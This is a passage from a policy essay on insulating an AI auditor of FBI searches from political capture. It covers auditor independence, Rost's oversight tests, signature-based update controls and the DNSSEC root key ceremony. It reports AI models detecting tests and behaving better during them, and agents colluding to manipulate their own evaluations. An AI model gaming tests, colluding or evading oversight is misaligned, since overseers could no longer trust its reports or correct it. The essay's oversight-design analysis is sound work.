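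Private testers also have to stay independent of the companies they test. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that claims about AI safety still rest entirely on tests run by the companies themselves or by outside firms they choose. It proposes a central clearinghouse to accredit and fund the testers.

Current American policy doesn't go that far. The White House's AI task force has a nonbinding accord with the leading AI companies, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed in early December on deadlines for four of the accord's goals. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, names the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.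 The White House has not always let outsiders check such arrangements. It finalised a voluntary framework for testing models in August but had still not released it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, companies would also choose and pay their own auditors and verifiers. The bill bars an auditor and a company from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars the company from tying payment to the result. But an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient, as the Gujarat experiment showed. The problem could be worse with so few customers. If five companies made up the whole market, losing one might cost a verifier a fifth of its income.

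The bill counters this by requiring the under secretary to revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected against catastrophic risk. The requirement doesn't apply if the verifier had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the company failed to make. That gives verifiers a strong reason to report problems, though perhaps not until a failure comes to light.

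The licence also gives the government a way to pressure verifiers. The licensing rules repeatedly require independence from the AI industry but not from the government. One ground for revocation is that new technology has made a verifier's methods obsolete, which someone could argue about almost any method in such a fast-moving field. Expert panels would advise on revocations, but the decision would belong to an under secretary whom the Commerce Secretary could dismiss.

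The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises the possibility that, with only about five leading developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a private system built from scratch. This is plausible if the main worry is the companies, but less convincing if it is the president, who can direct government testers every day.

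### Contracts that are hard to end

Wilf-Townsend agrees that private auditors can provide some insulation but is more cautious than Freedman. The government would still license and oversee the auditors. It would intervene only when it awarded or reviewed a licence or contract, and could not give them daily instructions as it can to an agency. Long contracts would make these interventions less frequent. The law could also require a formal process before the government ended a contract, so that nobody could dismiss an auditor "by letter on a Friday evening".

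American government contracts normally let the government cancel at its own convenience if it pays the contractor's costs. A law to protect auditors would have to exclude that right and list the permitted grounds for ending the contract. It should also specify who decides whether those grounds exist, so that the president's appointees do not run the process as they do in Cook's case.

Wilf-Townsend concedes that auditors have serious conflicts of interest. Credit rating agencies, which earned fees from the firms whose investments they rated, contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. An ineffective auditor can make a dangerous company look safe, and companies will try to influence the design of the auditing system from the start. Courts might also object if Congress gave private bodies too much government power. Wilf-Townsend concludes that a badly designed private system could easily be worse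 than a well-designed public agency, and doesn't think complete independence is possible or desirable.

Protection from the president need not weaken regulation. If a few companies come to dominate AI, a president may want to reward one and punish another. An auditor with a long contract could report the favoured company's failures as readily as it could contradict a false accusation against the one the president wants to punish.

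### When the government ignores the findings

A reader commenting on Freedman's article asks what would make an administration respect a measurement it dislikes. The reader thinks the government would not have waited for private testers to agree before acting in June. Auditors in other fields also rely on laws and the threat of lawsuits, whereas Freedman's plan trades legal protection for credibility.

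An administration can disregard testers' findings by restricting a model they consider safe or by leaving alone one they consider dangerous. The FRONTIER Act deals better with the first case, because the secretary would have to justify an emergency order in court. In the second case, a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours, but the secretary would only have to consider acting.

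Freedman proposes making the findings available to Congress, the states and the public, so that others can act when the president won't. The July bill partly does this. State attorneys general could choose to receive reports and could sue companies for up to $1 million per violation per day. But if the federal attorney general then sued over the same reporting or audit violations, the state's case would have to pause. An administration that wanted to protect a company could therefore delay a stronger state case by bringing a weak one of its own.

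This objection is strongest when the findings are about the government. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes the federal government's lawful activities, so its verifiers would report little about how the FBI used AI. If an AI auditor reported illegal searches, the agency that had to correct them would want to ignore the report. Another body, such as a court or a legislative committee, would need the power to act on it.

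### Illinois and Connecticut

The Supreme Court's removal rulings concern the president's power over federal officials. A state can still protect the members of its own commission from dismissal if the state's constitution allows it, and the president cannot fire them.

In late July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require yearly independent audits of leading AI developers' safety practices. Connecticut took a smaller step by creating a pilot programme in which state-approved organisations assess AI systems. Both laws rely on private auditors, which raises the same question of who chooses and pays them, but the auditors' findings don't have to go through the federal government.

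Congress could override such laws. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas including outside audits, and the summary from Trahan's office lists the Illinois law among the Act's targets. Hashim and colleagues say that none of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws. Even if the state laws survive, a state would find it very hard to audit the FBI, because federal agencies are largely immune from state regulation and the relevant records are secret.

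### Independence duties in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act gives its supervisors different degrees of independence. The European Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, through its AI Office. The office is part of the Commission and has no separate board whose members serve protected terms. EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from governments, but commissioners have other political interests. The Commission also negotiates trade agreements, so a foreign government that wants lenient treatment for its AI companies can press for it in trade talks with offers or threats.

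The AI Act partly separates measurement from decisions. A panel of independent scientific experts can alert the Commission to a general-purpose model that may pose a serious risk. But the Commission selects the experts and decides whether to investigate, which leaves the same gap as in Freedman's plan.

National authorities enforce most of the rules on other AI systems. Article 70 requires them to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias" and requires governments to give them adequate money and staff. It does not set terms of office or grounds for dismissal, so a government could probably give the job to officials who lack the protection of a central bank governor.

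The EU AI Act has stricter oversight rules for high-risk AI systems that police, border agencies and courts use. Article 74 requires each country to put these systems under its data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions. Members of such a body serve for at least four years, and the government can remove them early only for serious misconduct or if they no longer qualify for the post. EU law therefore protects supervisors most where the state has the strongest reason to interfere. American law now protects the leaders of the central bank from removal, but not those of most other regulators.

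Hungary's early removal of its data protection supervisor shows that a government can break a rule protecting a supervisor's independence and keep most of what it gained. The AI Act also protects only the authority that supervises an AI system. It does not require the organisation that trains or updates a protective AI system to be independent of the government the system checks.

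## Which features carry over to operating and updating a protective AI

Most of a central bank's protections would help a body that operates a protective AI, but several need technical backing. Lawmakers developed fixed terms, protected budgets and limits on dismissal for bodies whose power lies in their members' decisions. An operator body's power also depends on a computer file and the machines that run it. Even if its board members could not be dismissed, they could lose control of an AI auditor in an afternoon if a technician replaced the model.

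### Four differences from a central bank

A court can put a dismissed official back in office, but it can't make sure that every copy of an AI model is gone. Copying a model is also much faster than a court case. The Supreme Court took ten months to rule on Lisa Cook's dismissal from the Federal Reserve, while a model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills 2 terabytes and takes about 27 minutes to send over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. An engineer with access could probably retrain it to change one behaviour within hours. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, adds that human institutions rely on lasting identities and reputations, whereas people can copy, replace or reconfigure an AI agent, and concludes that the people or organisations who operate the agents have to be identifiable and answer for them.

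An AI auditor's failures are also harder to see than a central bank's. Statistical agencies publish inflation every month, so a central bank can't hide a bad year. If the auditor reports fewer violations, the FBI may be behaving better or the auditor may have become worse at finding them.

The board can hold legal office without physically controlling the weights and computers. Nobody can secretly set a different interest rate from the one the Federal Reserve chose, because markets would notice the same day. But if an AI auditor runs in a ministry's data centre, the ministry's staff could swap the model while the board members keep their titles and salaries.

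Finally, overseers may be unable to judge the system's reasoning. Legislators can question a central banker with the help of a few economists, but they may not be able to tell whether a model's explanation of a decision matches how it made that decision.

### Rost's six tests

Rost argues that democratic oversight has always assumed that overseers can roughly follow the thinking of those they oversee. Rost proposes six tests for any plan to give an AI system a role in governing people, and treats failing one of them as enough to make the plan inadequate:

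- Legitimacy: the people bound by a decision can follow the reasons for it and could reasonably accept them.
- Accountability: outsiders can see what the institution does, make it justify itself and penalise poor performance.
- Corrigibility: people can correct it or shut it down, in practice as well as in law.
- Non-domination: nobody holds an unchecked power to interfere in other people's lives, even one they never use.
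- Subsidiarity: the institution does only what more local bodies cannot, and its remit stays limited.
- Resilience: if the institution fails, the damage stays contained.

Rost illustrates each test with a different existing institution, using central banks for accountability. These banks publish minutes, their leaders testify, and politicians eventually choose new leaders. Legislators can use all of these checks because they can see for themselves whether inflation is on target. The checks also work separately, so a central bank that explains itself badly still has to answer questions.

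If overseers can't follow a system's reasoning, publishing that reasoning tells them little, and they can't judge the system's answers to their questions. They may also not know when a penalty is due, and Rost adds that a capable enough system might evade one. This lack of understanding weakens every part of accountability. It also weakens legitimacy, because people can't assess reasons they don't understand, and non-domination, because they can't effectively contest decisions they don't understand.

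Rost expects the other three tests to fail, each for a different reason. The system would have to accept limits it could overcome, its good results would tempt lawmakers to give it more work, and too much would depend on a single system.

Designers often count on safeguards to back each other up. Three independent checks that each catch half of all abuses will together catch seven in eight, but if all three depend on the same ability and overseers lose it, they may catch none.

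Rost's main case is a superintelligent system with binding authority, which is far more powerful than an auditor that reads search records and publishes reports. A companion paper, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), applied the six tests to existing arrangements. AI companies' voluntary safety commitments failed on legitimacy, accountability and non-domination, as the theory predicts. But Rost also rated courts' use of COMPAS, a simple tool for predicting reoffending, as strained on all three. Its maker kept the method secret, although any trained reviewer could have understood it. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests the most advanced models, was rated adequate on accountability and strained on the other two.

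The ratings are one person's judgement, and Rost acknowledges that they can't separate the effect of more capable AI from that of weak institutions. The theory convincingly explains why the three tests would fail together, but there is little evidence that this is already happening.

### Checking results and using other AI systems

Overseers could judge an AI auditor by its results instead of its reasoning, much as they judge a central bank by inflation. Rost thinks this is the most promising route to legitimacy but sees two problems when the system is far more capable than its overseers. The system's actions may affect so much that nobody can tell what would have happened without it. It may also understand the performance measures well enough to shape them.

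These problems are much smaller for an auditor that decides one case at a time. A lawyer can read the same search record and case file and reach an independent answer. A model may recognise a test and behave better during it, and in research that Rost cites, models detected tests with up to 80% accuracy. Overseers should therefore choose which cases to recheck after the auditor has decided them, when it can no longer change how it handled them.

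Random rechecks would catch general leniency more easily than a narrow bias. Suppose the auditor clears 7,000 searches, 70 of which were violations. Lawyers who recheck 300 at random have about a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. If the auditor wrongly clears only seven searches, all about the president's opponents, that chance falls to about 26%, and the lawyers would need to recheck roughly 2,400 searches for a 95% chance. Rechecking every search about a politician, judge or journalist would take less work. Neither method would find searches that the FBI's software never logged.

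Other AI systems could do some of the rechecking. If two systems each miss 10% of violations, 1% will get past both when their mistakes are independent, but 10% will when their mistakes are the same. Törnberg warns that supposedly separate AI agents may share models, training data and errors, so their agreement can be weak evidence. Törnberg recommends choosing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and recording each judgement before the reviewers see one another's.

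The checkers should also have no way to communicate with one another. According to Törnberg, about 1,200 agents in the OpenAI tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and organised efforts to manipulate their own evaluations.

Rost suggests limiting such systems to areas where people can assess the outcomes, and using several that check one another. An AI auditor could meet both conditions, and where the systems disagree, a lawyer can settle the case by reading the file. Rost's argument is therefore fairly weak against the auditor's everyday findings. It is stronger against updates, because whoever approves one has to predict how a model will behave in cases nobody has seen.

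### Technical counterparts to legal protection

Several technical controls protect a model much as boards, publication duties and slow appointments protect an institution. Most of them rely on digital signatures. Software computes a short fingerprint of the model file, and changing even one weight changes the fingerprint. Someone with a private key signs the fingerprint, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't forge it.

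- Shared approval: an update needs signatures from several people, so bribing or threatening one of them is not enough.
- Signed releases: the computers refuse to run a model without valid signatures. The signed package should include the specification and the software that prepares the records, since either could change the results.
- Public logs: the operator posts each version's fingerprint where nobody can quietly delete it, so outsiders can see when a new version appears.
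- Waiting periods: a new version starts work only weeks after its fingerprint appears, which gives people time to object or go to court.
- Reproducible tests: a second laboratory repeats the tests on the same version and should get the same results.
- Separate custody: the people who store the weights cannot approve changes to them, and no single organisation can unlock them alone.

Requiring more signatures for an update, like requiring a larger supermajority on a board, makes a bad update harder to approve but a good one easier to block. If k of n people must sign, an outsider has to win over k of them to get a bad update approved, or n − k + 1 to block a good one. With seven signers, a three-signature rule means winning over three people to approve an update and five to block it, and a five-signature rule reverses those numbers.

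None of these controls helps if the people they constrain can switch them off. A ministry that runs the computers could install software that ignores signatures, so outside inspectors need access to the machines as well as the log.

### The internet's root key

For years, most of these controls have protected a key that much of the internet relies on. The domain name system turns a name such as example.org into a computer's numerical address. DNSSEC adds signatures that let computers check that nobody has altered the answer. Every check starts from one key, the root key signing key. Someone who stole it could forge answers that computers would accept as genuine.

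An affiliate of ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, operates the key-signing key for the root zone, the internet's list of top-level names. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets out who can use the key, which stays inside tamper-resistant devices at secure sites. Activating a device takes three of seven outside officers, none affiliated with ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign, the company that manages the root zone. Another seven outsiders each hold a share of the key that protects the backups, and restoring that key takes five of them. They must prove every year that they still have their shares. If the operator loses track of a backup while moving it between sites, it must treat the key on that backup as compromised.

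The officers' cards all have the same PIN, 11223344, which appears in the published policy. The protection comes from the safes, the sealed bags and the rule that several people must be in the room.

The officers and ICANN's staff usually meet four times a year for a signing ceremony, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*. APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), by a participant from the internet community, describes how ICANN's staff follow a written script and carry out the signing, while the outsiders check seals and serial numbers but never handle the key. ICANN streams the ceremony live, and the scripts, audit logs, photographs and results of outside audits later go online on IANA's *DNSSEC Information* page.

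Replacing the key takes longer than a staggered board appointment in some agencies. IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers* shows that the operator generated the newest key in April 2024, published it in January 2025 and planned to start using it on 11 October 2026. The wait mainly gives computers around the world time to add the new key. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, relays ICANN's announcement that the change went as planned, though ICANN was investigating reports of some affected systems.

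The ceremony also has weak points. A failed safe lock once delayed it by two days. Both sites are in the United States, and APNIC's writer worries that the government could keep the outsiders away. The signatures expire, so blocking the ceremonies for long enough would disrupt the system. In April 2020 the operator updated its rules to cover signing further ahead when it has reason to doubt that later ceremonies can take place. An AI auditor's approval should not expire in this way, because the government could then switch off the auditor by preventing a meeting.

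Two differences limit the comparison with AI. The root key is a few hundred bytes and leaves its safe only to sign, whereas an AI auditor's weights fill many chips and must be in use all day. Special chips can keep the weights encrypted during use, but someone who has the machines and enough time might still extract them. The witnesses also check only that the staff follow the procedure. A group of key holders could follow every step and still sign a doctored model, so signing is useful only after independent tests.

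### Matching the features to the jobs

The table matches each feature to the operators' seven jobs: writing the specification, choosing training data, training, approving updates, holding the weights, running the computers and stopping the system. "Inference" marks a judgement that nobody has tested on an operator body. A named source supports only the practice listed beside it, and only in the source's own field.

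| Feature | Carries over to | Carries over with a technical counterpart | Fails for | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow mandate | Writing the specification | Approving updates, with reproducible tests of each goal | Holding the weights | Inference |
| Board with staggered terms | Writing the specification | Approving updates and holding the weights, with shared keys and waiting periods | Running the computers from day to day | Shared keys: IANA. The rest: inference |
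| Removal only for cause | Writing the specification, approving updates | Holding the weights, if dismissal does not hand over a member's key | Training by a contractor's staff | Inference |
| Independent funding | Choosing training data, testing updates | Running the computers, on machines the operator owns | Holding the weights, since money does not stop copying | Inference |
| Conflict rules | Choosing training data, training | Approving updates, with testers assigned at random and logs of who changed what | Running the computers, if the government owns them | Random assignment: Duflo and colleagues. The rest: inference |
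| Duty to publish | Writing the specification, stopping the system | Approving updates, with a public log | Choosing training data, if the records are secret | Public records: IANA. The rest: inference |
| Open override | Writing the specification | Stopping the system, with a signed and logged command | Training, holding the weights | Inference |

Legal protection works best for writing the specification, because that job is the most like a central bank's. People deliberate, produce a text and can defend it in public. Legal protection is least effective for holding the weights and running the computers, where one person with access can act alone and in secret. An operator body that copied only the Federal Reserve's statute would therefore leave those jobs, which are the most exposed, almost unprotected.

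### A design for the surveillance auditor

An AI auditor of the FBI's searches could combine these features. The design below is an illustration, and lawmakers could reasonably choose different numbers.

The auditor would read every search record and publish violations, but could not fine anyone or stop a search. This restriction gives the board its best chance of keeping legal protection after *Slaughter*. The surveillance court and the congressional intelligence committees would receive the full findings and decide how to respond.

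Seven board members would serve single seven-year terms, with one ending each year. Each party's leader in the House and in the Senate would choose one member. The other three would need the agreement of three of those four leaders, so neither party could choose them alone. If any seat stayed empty for 90 days, officials would fill it by lot from a list of qualified people. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes a partial precedent, a list the National Academy of Sciences keeps to help presidents nominate members of a nuclear safety board.

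Congress's audit office would appoint a separate panel of lawyers, former analysts and privacy specialists to write the specification. The board could accept a draft or send it back with reasons, but could not rewrite it, and the engineers could not change it. This would make it harder to weaken the definition of "query" through a single group.

An endowment of $1.25 billion would cover running costs of $50 million a year, and an independent trustee would hold it outside the Treasury.

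A routine update would take at least 90 days:

1. The supplier delivers the new version with its training records, and the operator posts the fingerprint in the public log.
2. Two teams from different organisations test it for 60 days. A public advocate with a security clearance can see the results and object.
3. For another 30 days it runs beside the approved version on the same records. It cannot publish anything, and lawyers read every case on which the two versions disagree.
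4. Five of the seven board members must vote for the update.
5. Three of seven outside key holders confirm that the fingerprint matches the version the teams tested, and sign it.

The key holders need a lower threshold because they check only the match, and a high threshold would give them a second veto. Four board members could immediately return the auditor to an earlier approved version. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a similar rule for a government AI project, in which reversible decisions would need a simple majority and decisions that are hard to undo would need a supermajority. Any engineer could stop an update for a few days by reporting a danger, but longer pauses would need approval from more senior people.

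Because of the delay, if a new version fixed a serious error that earlier versions share, the auditor would keep making that error for three months while human reviewers corrected it by hand.

### Running the design against four attacks

Suppose the president dismisses the three jointly chosen members. The law is unsettled. *DC Circuit weighs Trump's takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (Birle, 2026) reported in November that an appeals court was considering the removal of members from two more boards. While the dismissed members sue, the remaining four can't approve an update, because the rule requires five votes even when seats are empty. The last approved version keeps running and publishing, and the statute bars permanent successors until a court has ruled.

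The president could stop the AI auditor from being updated but could not tamper with it. To keep the un-updated version useful, the statute should require the FBI to give notice of software changes and keep producing records in the old format until the board approves a matching update.

Packing the board would be slow, because one party's leaders would need five years to fill its five seats even if they made every appointment. Under the split system they can choose only two members directly, so they would have to win over all three joint members to approve a bad update. But Congress could pass an ordinary law that added seats or abolished the key holders, and the president would presumably sign it. The United States has no equivalent of the European treaty to prevent this, so the design only forces a hostile majority to act in public.

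The endowment would protect the auditor from a yearly budget cut, but costs could outgrow it. If half of the $50 million went to computing and the price of computing doubled, the body would need $75 million a year and an endowment of almost $1.9 billion. The statute could also return the budget to Congress's control if a court let the president dismiss the members at will.

The FBI could weaken the auditor more easily by withholding records, because it would not need anyone's vote. To help detect this, the auditor could publish a daily count of the records it received, which the Justice Department and the court could compare with their own counts. A mismatch would show that records were missing, but the counts would still match if the FBI sent all three the same incomplete logs.

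The design is weakest against seizure of the computers. No signature or tenure rule can stop armed agents from entering a data centre. Whoever takes the machines can switch the auditor off and may be able to copy the weights, then use the copy to find wording that would pass an audit. A second site in a court building would help only while the FBI kept sending it records. Sites abroad would be safer from the president, but the government would be very unlikely to allow secret search records to leave the country.

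The signatures would still make it hard for the government to pass off an altered auditor as the approved one. The court and the committees could check whether each report came from a signed version, if separately guarded machines signed the reports. The government could stop the auditor, but it would have trouble making it produce false reports that the court accepted.

### When the operators become the captors

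The more insulated the operators are, the more damage they could do themselves. They would see secret searches and could choose which officials to embarrass. They could quietly train the auditor to ignore their friends, or threaten to publish findings unless Congress gave them more power. Even well-behaved operators would fail Rost's test of non-domination if nobody could check them.

Their expertise makes this harder to prevent. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on AI in policing, argues that a body evaluating such systems must be independent of suppliers, the police and the parts of government that have promised gains from AI. But few people can do this work. According to the paper, the evaluator may become the only body able to judge its own evaluations.

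The FBI and the Justice Department should therefore keep some human reviewers, even if the AI auditor is cheaper and more accurate. Without them, in a few years there might be nobody left who could tell whether the auditor was wrong. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) makes a broader case, on constitutional grounds, for dividing power over AI among institutions that check one another, and keeping human reviewers fits that case.

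A second body should audit the operators. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) sets out terms for an independent body that would judge AI developers' answers about who controls their systems, and several of those terms would suit an auditor of the operators. The test of independence is who can remove a member and who pays them. No funder may see a judgement before publication unless it is about that funder. The organisation under review sees the judgement before publication, and its reply appears unchanged beside the judgement.

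Elected politicians also need an override, because an audit alone cannot stop operators who ignore it. Hastings-Woodhouse would let the president order an immediate halt to training in a government AI project, which makes sense if the main danger is the AI. Here the override should belong to Congress, because the president runs the government under audit.

Congress would have to use the override openly and in writing, as the governments of Canada and Australia must when they overrule their central banks. A majority in each chamber could pause the auditor, return it to an earlier approved version or send the specification back to the panel. Congress would have to give its reasons in the order, which would appear in the public log and lapse after 90 days unless both chambers voted again. Congress could not use the override to install a new model or obtain the weights, so it would have no quick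 way to turn the auditor against its opponents.

A Congress loyal to the president could pause the auditor repeatedly. Requiring a two-thirds vote would prevent that, but it would let a corrupt board survive with the support of just over a third of one chamber. A simple majority is probably better because a pause is public and reversible, and the human reviewers would still be working. Congress should also have to renew the auditor's mandate, perhaps every ten years, so that operators who had gradually widened their role would have to defend it.
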